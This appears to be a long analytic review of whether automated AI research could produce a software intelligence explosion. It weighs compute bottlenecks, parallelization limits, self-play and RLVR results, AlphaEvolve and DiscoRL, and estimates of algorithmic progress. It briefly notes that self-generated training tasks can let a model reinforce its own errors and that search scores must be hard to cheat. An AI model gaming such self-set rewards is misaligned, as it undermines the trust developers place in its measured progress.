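Davidson calls the compute bottleneck the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but thinks ρ is closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. He notes that the manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold change is a guess. Most also cover short periods, and estimates over longer periods give higher values, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory within days or weeks. Even if they could, they would still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

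The manufacturing figures also describe the effect of adding workers, whereas AIs doing research could become smarter and faster too. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If they are right, the cap must be above 5.7, because replacing ordinary researchers with the best human ones would already exceed that. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they are about AI research rather than manufacturing.

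Davidson proposes running smaller experiments and extrapolating from them, which would help with improvements that work the same way at every scale. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Erdil (2025) argues in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that most important innovations work only at large scale.

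Better-chosen experiments would save compute at any scale. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a test in which an agent run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a small training program and found about 20 that helped. A researcher who knew in advance which changes would work could have run only those 20 trials. That 35-fold saving is the most that better judgement could achieve in this test, because it can only eliminate failed trials. Skilled human researchers probably run fewer failed trials than Karpathy's agent did, so better judgement would save them less.

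Davidson's best reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, whatever the value of σ. Effort again rises in proportion to efficiency, the cap disappears, and progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

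This fails if trials have to stay close to the size of the largest models. If each trial needs 1 percent of the compute of the main training run, a developer that spends as much compute on trials as on that run gets 100 trials, however efficient its algorithms become. The two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model differ on this point. One counts raw compute, and the other counts trials near the size of the largest models.

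Davidson answers that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though such trials became scarcer because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. More researchers may have made up for some of the shortage. With ρ at −0.4, half as many trials and ten times the labour would still make research about 46 percent faster. But if ideas were also getting much harder to find, an increase that small could hardly have kept progress going for ten years. The history therefore counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck, though it can't show what would happen with a million times the labour.

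Davidson also finds a cap below 10 implausible, after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low cap. He prefers a ρ between −0.2 and 0, and thinks the choice within that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, the choice seems to matter sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0.

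Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone will raise effective compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. Erdil gives about a 10 percent chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. If software progress tripled effective compute each year, a 100,000-fold gain would take about ten and a half years, so Davidson's scenario also requires roughly a tenfold acceleration, but for a whole year. Erdil's figure is lower partly because he doubts that AI will soon be able to do a researcher's whole job.

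If λ and β are 1, even a cap of 32 would be too low for Davidson's explosion, because efficiency would rise only about 36-fold in a year. The explosion would require a ρ closer to zero, experiments that need less compute as algorithms improve, or ideas that become only slightly harder to find.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors produces a singularity within six years. But this growth also comes from progress in other research sectors and reinvested economic output, so the result doesn't show that software could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

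### Dividing the work among a million researchers

Factors other than chips could also cap research speed. Tadepalli used the same kind of function but replaced chips with tasks that only people can do. Full automation would remove that limit, but *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes one that would remain. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as many goods, but doubling all the inputs to research may not double the discoveries, because two teams may discover the same algorithm. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

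Jones's equation allows for duplicated work through λ, but it assumes that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. With λ at 0.8, a million times as many researchers would make progress 63,000 times as fast, completing a year's work in about eight minutes. Trammell finds such unlimited speed implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

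Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can work usefully at the same time. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can divide its work among only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing. Better methods, which he calls parallelization technology, raise the ceiling. His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

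- If it rises at least as fast as effective research inputs, the standard models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than those inputs but faster than the technology being improved, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but can't make it keep rising.

An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but we could no longer predict one from an r above 1 alone.

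Experiments account for part of the ceiling on research speed because many of their steps have to happen in order. In gradient descent, each change to the weights starts from the result of the previous one. More chips allow more training runs side by side, but they can't carry out all the steps of one run at once. If a trial takes a week and researchers need its result to design the next, they get through 52 rounds a year, however many trials each round contains. Faster chips would ease this limit much more than additional chips of the same speed.

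Trying every possible model at once is also infeasible. A model with 10 trillion weights of one bit each has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Trammell calculates that storing them all with today's technology would require a device far larger than the distance light has travelled since the Big Bang.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers a related limit, a minimum time for each round of improvement. Progress accelerates while AI shortens the rounds, settles into steady exponential growth once they can't get any shorter, and eventually levels off. The steady phase could still be extremely fast. If each round doubles efficiency and takes a month, efficiency rises about 4,000-fold in a year.

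Coordination accounts for the rest of Trammell's ceiling. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell thinks this could bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But similar researchers make similar mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. He also notes that AI researchers could speed up progress by becoming more intelligent, even if their number stayed the same.

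There is little direct evidence of where the ceiling lies. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, one agent can match one person on an optimisation problem, but two agents can't match two people, because agents soon run out of improvements they can find. This result mixes two effects that Trammell wants to separate, the limits of parallel work and the growing difficulty of the problem. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same task, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

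*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls more broadly for tests because experts disagree wildly about how much AI researchers would speed up progress. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* supports building the tools for such tests but says the tests would probably reveal little yet, because agents that can do only part of the research may run out of useful work even if agents that can do all of it would not.

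### Losses in the loop

Lambert's argument for "lossy" self-improvement also starts from the limits of parallel work. He illustrates it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel on N workers and the rest can't, the job runs 1/((1−p) + p/N) times as fast. When p is 90 percent, even unlimited workers make it only ten times as fast. When p is 50 percent, the formula is identical to the production function with ρ at −1, which has a cap of 2. However, buying chips would not raise Lambert's cap if the part that can't run in parallel is judgement.

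Lambert's example is a researcher who directs AI agents. Three or four agents help a lot, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. He expects AI models to have the same trouble when they direct the agents. He gives no evidence for this, and an AI that planned research better than people could raise the limit considerably.

Gains can also shrink between one step of the loop and the next. Lambert points out that a lower error on test text does not always make a model more useful, and that getting better at some tasks does not necessarily make it better at designing experiments. Suppose a 10 percent gain on the test becomes a 5 percent gain in usefulness and a 2 percent gain in research ability. In the terms of Cunningham and colleagues, those two steps have a combined elasticity of 0.2, so the rest of the loop would have to be five times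 as strong to compensate.

Lambert's experience makes such losses plausible. AutoML methods automatically search for better model designs and settings. Many people expected them to transform the field during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but they never changed how he worked. He also estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. He acknowledges that today's agents can do far more than AutoML could, so AutoML's history is weak evidence about them.

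Wasted effort could prevent acceleration only if the wasted share grew with the workforce. If agents always wasted half their work, every round would take longer, but the threshold would not change, just as δ does not affect it in Jones's equation. Lambert says the wasted share does grow with the workforce, but he offers no measurements of how quickly.

Lambert adds that people will continue to decide which projects get chips. In March 2026 agents made mostly local improvements costing less than $1 million a day, and he doubts that companies will let AI models run experiments from start to finish on billions of dollars' worth of compute. He considers this a minor source of friction. It would matter more if experiments limited the speed of research, because K in the production function would then include only the chips that managers let the AI researchers use.

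## Working systems that turned computing power into better learning and planning

Growth models can't show whether an AI can improve itself, but several working systems have partly done so, using compute to gain skill or find better algorithms with little human help. The clearest early examples are board-game programs from 2017. Their training loop is easy to follow, and developers now train language models with a version of it.

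### From random moves to superhuman play

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the company DeepMind, started with random weights and learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop of three steps:

1. A neural network takes a board position as input. It gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.
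2. Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. The search concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions, while still trying some neglected ones. The moves it explores most are usually much stronger than the network's own first choice.
3. After the game, gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the search's, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the real result. The improved network then guides the next search.

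Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the error that training reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the network's prediction of it, and p and π are the probabilities that the network and the search give each move. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 percent and the search gives it 60 percent. Training pushes the network's probability towards 60 percent, so the next search starts from a better guess and can use its simulations to look further ahead. Researchers call this pattern expert iteration because a fast network learns to imitate a slow expert, the search, which makes the search stronger in turn.

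AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on the moves of human experts. That network predicted expert moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

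A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. With search, it reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games. When it played the network's highest-rated move without searching, its rating was 3,055. That gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Even so, the network alone came close to the 3,144 rating of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that had beaten the European champion using search on 176 graphics chips. Training had stored in the network's weights much of what AlphaGo Fan had to compute during the game.

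AlphaZero applied almost the same method to three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported the results in the table.

| Game | Games of self-play | Total training time | Time to overtake a champion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | under 2 hours (Elmo) |
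| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

These times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate the games. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years on one. Self-play is unusually easy to speed up this way because thousands of games can run at the same time, independently of each other, while most research can't be divided like this.

AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. Better evaluation of each position made up for searching almost 900 times fewer of them. AlphaZero did not use 900 times less compute, however, because its neural network needed far more arithmetic to evaluate a position than Stockfish did.

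These programs turned compute into superhuman skill without any human examples, but they never improved their own learning algorithm. The search procedure and the error formula stayed the same from the first game to the last. People made the algorithmic advances between versions, some of them large. In tests by the AlphaGo Zero team, a newer network design added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. The skill was also narrow. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network that AlphaZero trained for chess cannot play Go well.

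### The exchange rate between training and search

A developer with a fixed stock of chips must divide them between training a system and running it. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how well training and computation during play substitute for each other in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and had saved versions of them play each other.

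On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search compute per move. This held until almost no search remained. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement, because search has to find a good move in only one position while training has to improve play in all of them. But a developer trains a program once, while the program searches at every move, so extra training saves compute overall if the program is used heavily.

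This exchange lets a fixed stock of chips be used more flexibly, but it doesn't remove the need for more chips. In Hex, in the range where compute helped, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, so a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Even a system that learned got only a steady gain in rating from each multiplication of compute, although Yudkowsky had expected cleverer systems to get better returns than Deep Blue's raw search. Each training run also improved quickly and then levelled off. Each improvement helped produce the next, but with a fixed network and algorithm, progress did not keep accelerating.

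Jones found no sudden jumps, and results on small boards accurately predicted results on larger ones. This gives some support to Davidson's proposal that AI researchers could run small experiments and extrapolate. However, Jones extrapolated the performance of one known algorithm, which is easier than using small trials to predict which new algorithm will work best at large scale.

### The same loop in language models

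Language models now learn in a similar way from problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics with known answers or code with tests. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o1 was among the first large-scale uses of the method for reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first model with downloadable weights to match o1.

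In a common version, the model writes eight answers to the same problem, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, though nobody has graded the intermediate steps. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

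In language models, longer reasoning takes the place of AlphaZero's search. A model that writes at length before it answers can try an approach, find a mistake and start again, and training reinforces these behaviors when they lead to right answers. But AlphaGo Zero's search nearly always gave the network better moves to imitate than it would have chosen without search, while a language model in RLVR learns from whichever of its own attempts succeed.

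That makes the starting model much more important. Yue and colleagues note that there are vastly more ways to continue a text than moves in a game of Go, so a model with random weights would almost never produce a right answer to learn from. RLVR therefore starts with a model that has already learned from human writing, so only the game programs learned without any human examples.

Language models also need a supply of suitable problems. AlphaZero always had an opponent at its own level because it played itself. Some developers try to reproduce this by having a model generate its own tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, treats such methods as a further step towards independence from people, but warns that gains become harder to trust as the reward depends more on the model itself. For example, a model that writes a problem with a wrong answer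 key can train itself to repeat the mistake.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

AI that only became more reliable at things it could already do would eventually run out of improvements. To test whether RLVR does more than improve reliability, Yue and colleagues gave models many tries at each problem before and after training. If a model solves a problem even once in 256 tries, it was able to find the solution. The table gives the percentage of hard mathematics problems solved by Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights that was not trained on these problems.

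| RLVR training steps | Solved in one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

RLVR almost tripled the model's success rate on a single try, but reduced the number of problems it could solve when given many tries. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the model solved 23 before RLVR and 19 after, and all 19 were among the original 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR draws out abilities the model already has. They found that learning from a stronger model's answers adds new abilities, but this doesn't help a developer whose model is already the strongest.

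A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues print as correct one of the base model's answers that contains two errors, 1,924 for 2,024 and 805 for 905, which happen to cancel out. But they checked the reasoning on the hardest problems by hand and found valid solutions to most of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

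Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, instead attribute the decline to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight tries is almost certain to solve it within 256, since the chance of failing every time is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can hardly improve the 256-try score, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can stop it from solving other problems. In their experiment, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the single-try score rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the 256-try score fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

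Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, using a method that makes wrong answers less likely even when there is no right answer to reinforce. The 256-try score rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Ordinary training also enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had never solved, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

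The best evidence for new abilities comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language of letter-replacement rules, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". Solving the harder problems one rule at a time took more steps than the answer length allowed. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved nothing on the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries because it had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a".

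The result carried over to Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, when it was simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved circuits that needed such shortcuts, even in 1,024 tries. Afterwards, it solved 57 of 160 within 16 tries. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a type of shortcut that its training had never required. These problems were hard mainly because of the length limit, so the base model might have solved many of them with a higher limit. But doing in one step what used to take several is still a gain when compute is scarce, and it resembles how AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the results of its search.

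The new procedures still depended on the model's earlier training. When Abdulsalam and colleagues changed that training so that the model saw single steps but few chains of steps, the shortcuts never reliably appeared.

Studies of the models' internal workings also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that training changed a model's outputs but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) offers a way to reconcile such results. Models in RLVR rely heavily on what the base model already learned, so they improve mostly on easy problems. Learning hard problems can extend their abilities, but they forget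 some easy ones in the process.

RLVR can therefore build new abilities out of existing skills, though the standard recipe mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. It is uncertain how far this holds for the largest models, because the studies by Yue, Chen and Abdulsalam and their colleagues all used models with at most 32 billion weights. Reliability also matters more to an AI researcher than the debate suggests, because one right answer among 256 is useful only if something can pick it out, and in AI research that may take 256 trial runs. The loss of rare solutions matters more when answers are easy to check. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that extra inference compute helps on exactly the problems a model solves only occasionally.

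### Searching for better algorithms

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves programs instead of its own weights. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an evolutionary loop in which Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and a database keeps promising versions as starting points for the next round. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer, better ideas.

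Google has used several of AlphaEvolve's results. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide compute. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the core calculations in Gemini by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. In mathematics, it found a method of multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, beating a record that had stood since 1969.

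The training result is a complete but very small loop of self-improvement, since Gemini helped shorten the training of Gemini. Judging by the numbers, the calculation took up only about 5 percent of training time, so eliminating it would have saved only that much. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a 1 percent saving equals about three days of normal progress. Halving the training time would take about 69 such savings in a row.

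Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports that the system had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. In two days it also found better rules for managing fast-access memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain is much larger than Gemini's 1 percent, probably because Google's engineers had already optimised Gemini's training heavily, leaving fewer easy improvements. The update gives no new figure for Gemini, and it can't show how often the system fails because the company selected its best results.

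All of this depends on a score that a computer can calculate quickly and that is hard to cheat. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator that calculates this score, which can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores would lead it to valid solutions. A two-day search may follow a much longer human effort to define what it should look for. Agents doing open-ended research often have no such score.

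### Machine-made learning rules

AlphaEvolve made an existing training process faster. A Google DeepMind team (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) went further and had a machine discover the learning rule itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the formula that turns an agent's experience into changes to its weights. In this system, a second neural network, the meta-network, replaced that formula.

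The meta-network began with random weights, so at first its rule was useless. Hundreds of agents used the rule to learn, each in its own environment. The program then measured their performance and calculated how to change the meta-network so that agents using it would learn better. Repeating this many times produced a rule called DiscoRL.

Oh and colleagues discovered the first version of DiscoRL using 57 Atari games, and it also worked in two other collections of games that they had not used to discover it. They then added those collections to the discovery process and tested both versions on three further games. DiscoRL matched or beat the best human-designed rules on several difficult benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more weights than those used to discover it, and it improved as the researchers added more environments and experience. This is direct evidence that more computing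 power can produce better learning algorithms, at least for games. It also suggests that a fixed stock of chips would limit the process, because testing each rule requires training agents with it.

Work in 2026 replaced the meta-network with language models that write learning rules as code. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), the search excluded standard mechanisms to push the language model towards unfamiliar rules. After further tuning, some of these rules were competitive on common control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports a median improvement of 39.8 percent over its own version of a standard algorithm on 17 control tasks. The score rose by 1 percent on one walking task but more than doubled on a running task. On an object-pushing task, the average score rose from 5 to 1,825, but with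 a spread of 1,875, so the new rule probably worked well in some runs and hardly at all in others.

None of these discoveries improved the process that made them. DiscoRL trains game-playing agents but was itself trained by a method that people designed. The language models that wrote new rules for simulated robots were not trained with those rules. *DiscoGen* (2026) proposes a way to partly address this limitation, using a program that can generate billions of different algorithm-discovery tasks. Developers could use these tasks to train AI agents to discover algorithms, much as they now use mathematics problems to train reasoning.

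## Historical records: how fast algorithms improve and what research effort buys

Most of the numbers in the growth models come from records of how fast human researchers have improved AI algorithms over the decades, and how much effort it took. These numbers are the rate of algorithmic progress, the return to research r, and the elasticity of substitution σ between researchers and compute.

In some fields, the rate of algorithmic progress is easy to measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a "time leap challenge" for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The organisers ran programs from 2019 on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better algorithms helped about as much as twenty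 years of better hardware.

The same swap with full-sized language models would cost far too much, so researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the gain in capability that added training compute does not explain.

### Five estimates

Suppose a model from 2023 needed 100 units of compute to reach a certain score, and a model from 2025 reached it with 10. Algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Models with matching scores are rare, though, so most studies fit a formula to many models at once. Ho and colleagues started from a standard formula for a language model's error in predicting text:

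error = a/N^x + b/D^y

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and a, b, x and y are constants. Newer models do better than this formula predicts from their size and data alone. The 2024 study accounts for this by making each weight and each word of data count for a constant percentage more every year. Fitted to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the adjusted formula implies that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

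Ho and colleagues also pooled their ten best-fitting formulas, which gave a slightly faster rate. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that rate implies a 22,000-fold gain, while training compute grew about a millionfold. But no comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, so the total may not be reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold a year.

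Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by METR's time horizon instead. Their calculation rests on this relation:

growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

The elasticity e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent. They estimated it at about 0.45 from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. At that elasticity, a horizon that doubles every seven months requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Training compute grows roughly fourfold a year, and they calculate that algorithms must contribute the remaining 3.5-fold.

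That result is sensitive to e. If e were 0.35, the same trends would imply algorithmic progress of more than sevenfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues warn against relying too much on two model families.

Broader measures of capability give higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its main approach gives an improvement of sixfold a year, a simpler regression gives 20-fold, and direct comparisons of similar models centre on tenfold. Anson Ho, the first author of both this study and the 2024 one, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess for all stages of training was tenfold a year, though he indicated that it could easily change.

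The growth models also require an estimate of how much computing power a trained model uses when it runs, because that determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers caused part of the fall, so they looked separately at models with downloadable weights, which have thin profit margins because any company can offer them. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

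An earlier study found prices falling by up to 1,000-fold a year, but it measured the price per word fragment, and recent models write many more fragments before answering. The rate also depends heavily on the models' score. On a test of graduate-level science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models and only 1.7-fold among the lowest.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the best models grew larger and produced longer chains of reasoning. A developer that always used its newest model as a researcher would therefore not have gained three times as many copies each year.

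| Estimate | Evidence | Period | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 2019–2025 | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | Up to 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 across model families |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a fixed science score | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
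| Epoch AI's review | Judgement from the literature | Recent years | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The differences compound quickly. After three years, algorithms are 20 times as efficient if they improve 2.7-fold a year, and 1,000 times as efficient if they improve tenfold a year.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is noise, because each comparison rests on few models. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair to a full year would give an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

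The statistical studies avoid such absurdities by making assumptions, but these also cause errors. The 2025 benchmark study assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. If one developer has both better methods and more chips than its rivals, the formula counts some of the gain from its methods as gain from its chips. Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could make the estimate far too high or too low, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. Compute and algorithms also improved together for years, which makes their effects hard to separate by any method.

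The studies also cover different stages of training. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Early reasoning models, which were trained this way, gained roughly tenfold in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. The newer studies capture some of the gains from later stages, but few people outside the companies know how much compute those stages use.

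Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, also inflates the figures. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with about 3 percent of the training compute. That looks like a 30-fold gain because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

The training experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that the size of the gain from better algorithms depends on how much compute a developer uses, so there may be no single rate of algorithmic progress.

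### Better algorithms or better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model should have been about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not very different. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge offers an explanation. All the formulas count any improvement that doesn't come from compute as algorithmic progress, including better training data.

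Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. He also points to Scale AI and Surge AI, which each earn around $1 billion a year. As far as he can tell, most of that comes from labelling data for large AI companies.

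He admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed a test in which old and new model designs are trained on old and new data with the same compute. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in 2026, describes such a test. It combined a published model recipe and a public data collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and measured the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching recipes over the same period cut it by a factor of 3.7.

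The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. Adding their separate effects together explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores, so a better recipe did not need particular data to work. Changing both reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Multiplying the separate savings would give a larger factor, 44, but effects that add up in test scores need not multiply in compute.

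The result supports Millidge, but only for small models. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a millionth of what the leading models of 2024 used. Small models have little capacity to spare, so they benefit more from carefully filtered data, and many changes to model designs were meant to keep very large runs stable. The small scale of the runs also helps explain why the yearly gain was well below the threefold gain in the 2024 study.

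If most progress came from better data, automated researchers might find it easier to continue. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed that they could find much of this improvement by trial and error, training on different selections of data and keeping the best one. Ho adds that better practice environments for reinforcement learning might even be enough for a software intelligence explosion. But filtering the internet can improve data only so far, and AI companies also pay doctors and other experts to write examples. A self-improving system on a fixed stock of chips would have to replace that human work.

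Millidge's argument also weakens a reason Cunningham and colleagues gave for worrying less about data shortages. They relied on the 2024 study's finding that most algorithmic progress came from getting more out of the same data, but Ho and colleagues say their formula cannot distinguish better use of data from better data. If the data itself improved, the finding does not show that developers can do without new data.

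### Estimates of the return to research

Because r is a ratio of growth rates, estimating it requires a record of both algorithmic efficiency and research effort. The best record comes from Stockfish, the free chess program that AlphaZero beat. Volunteers test every proposed change by playing versions of the program against each other, and they publish the gain in rating. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and used the number of tests as its measure of research effort. It estimated r at 0.83, just below the threshold of 1.

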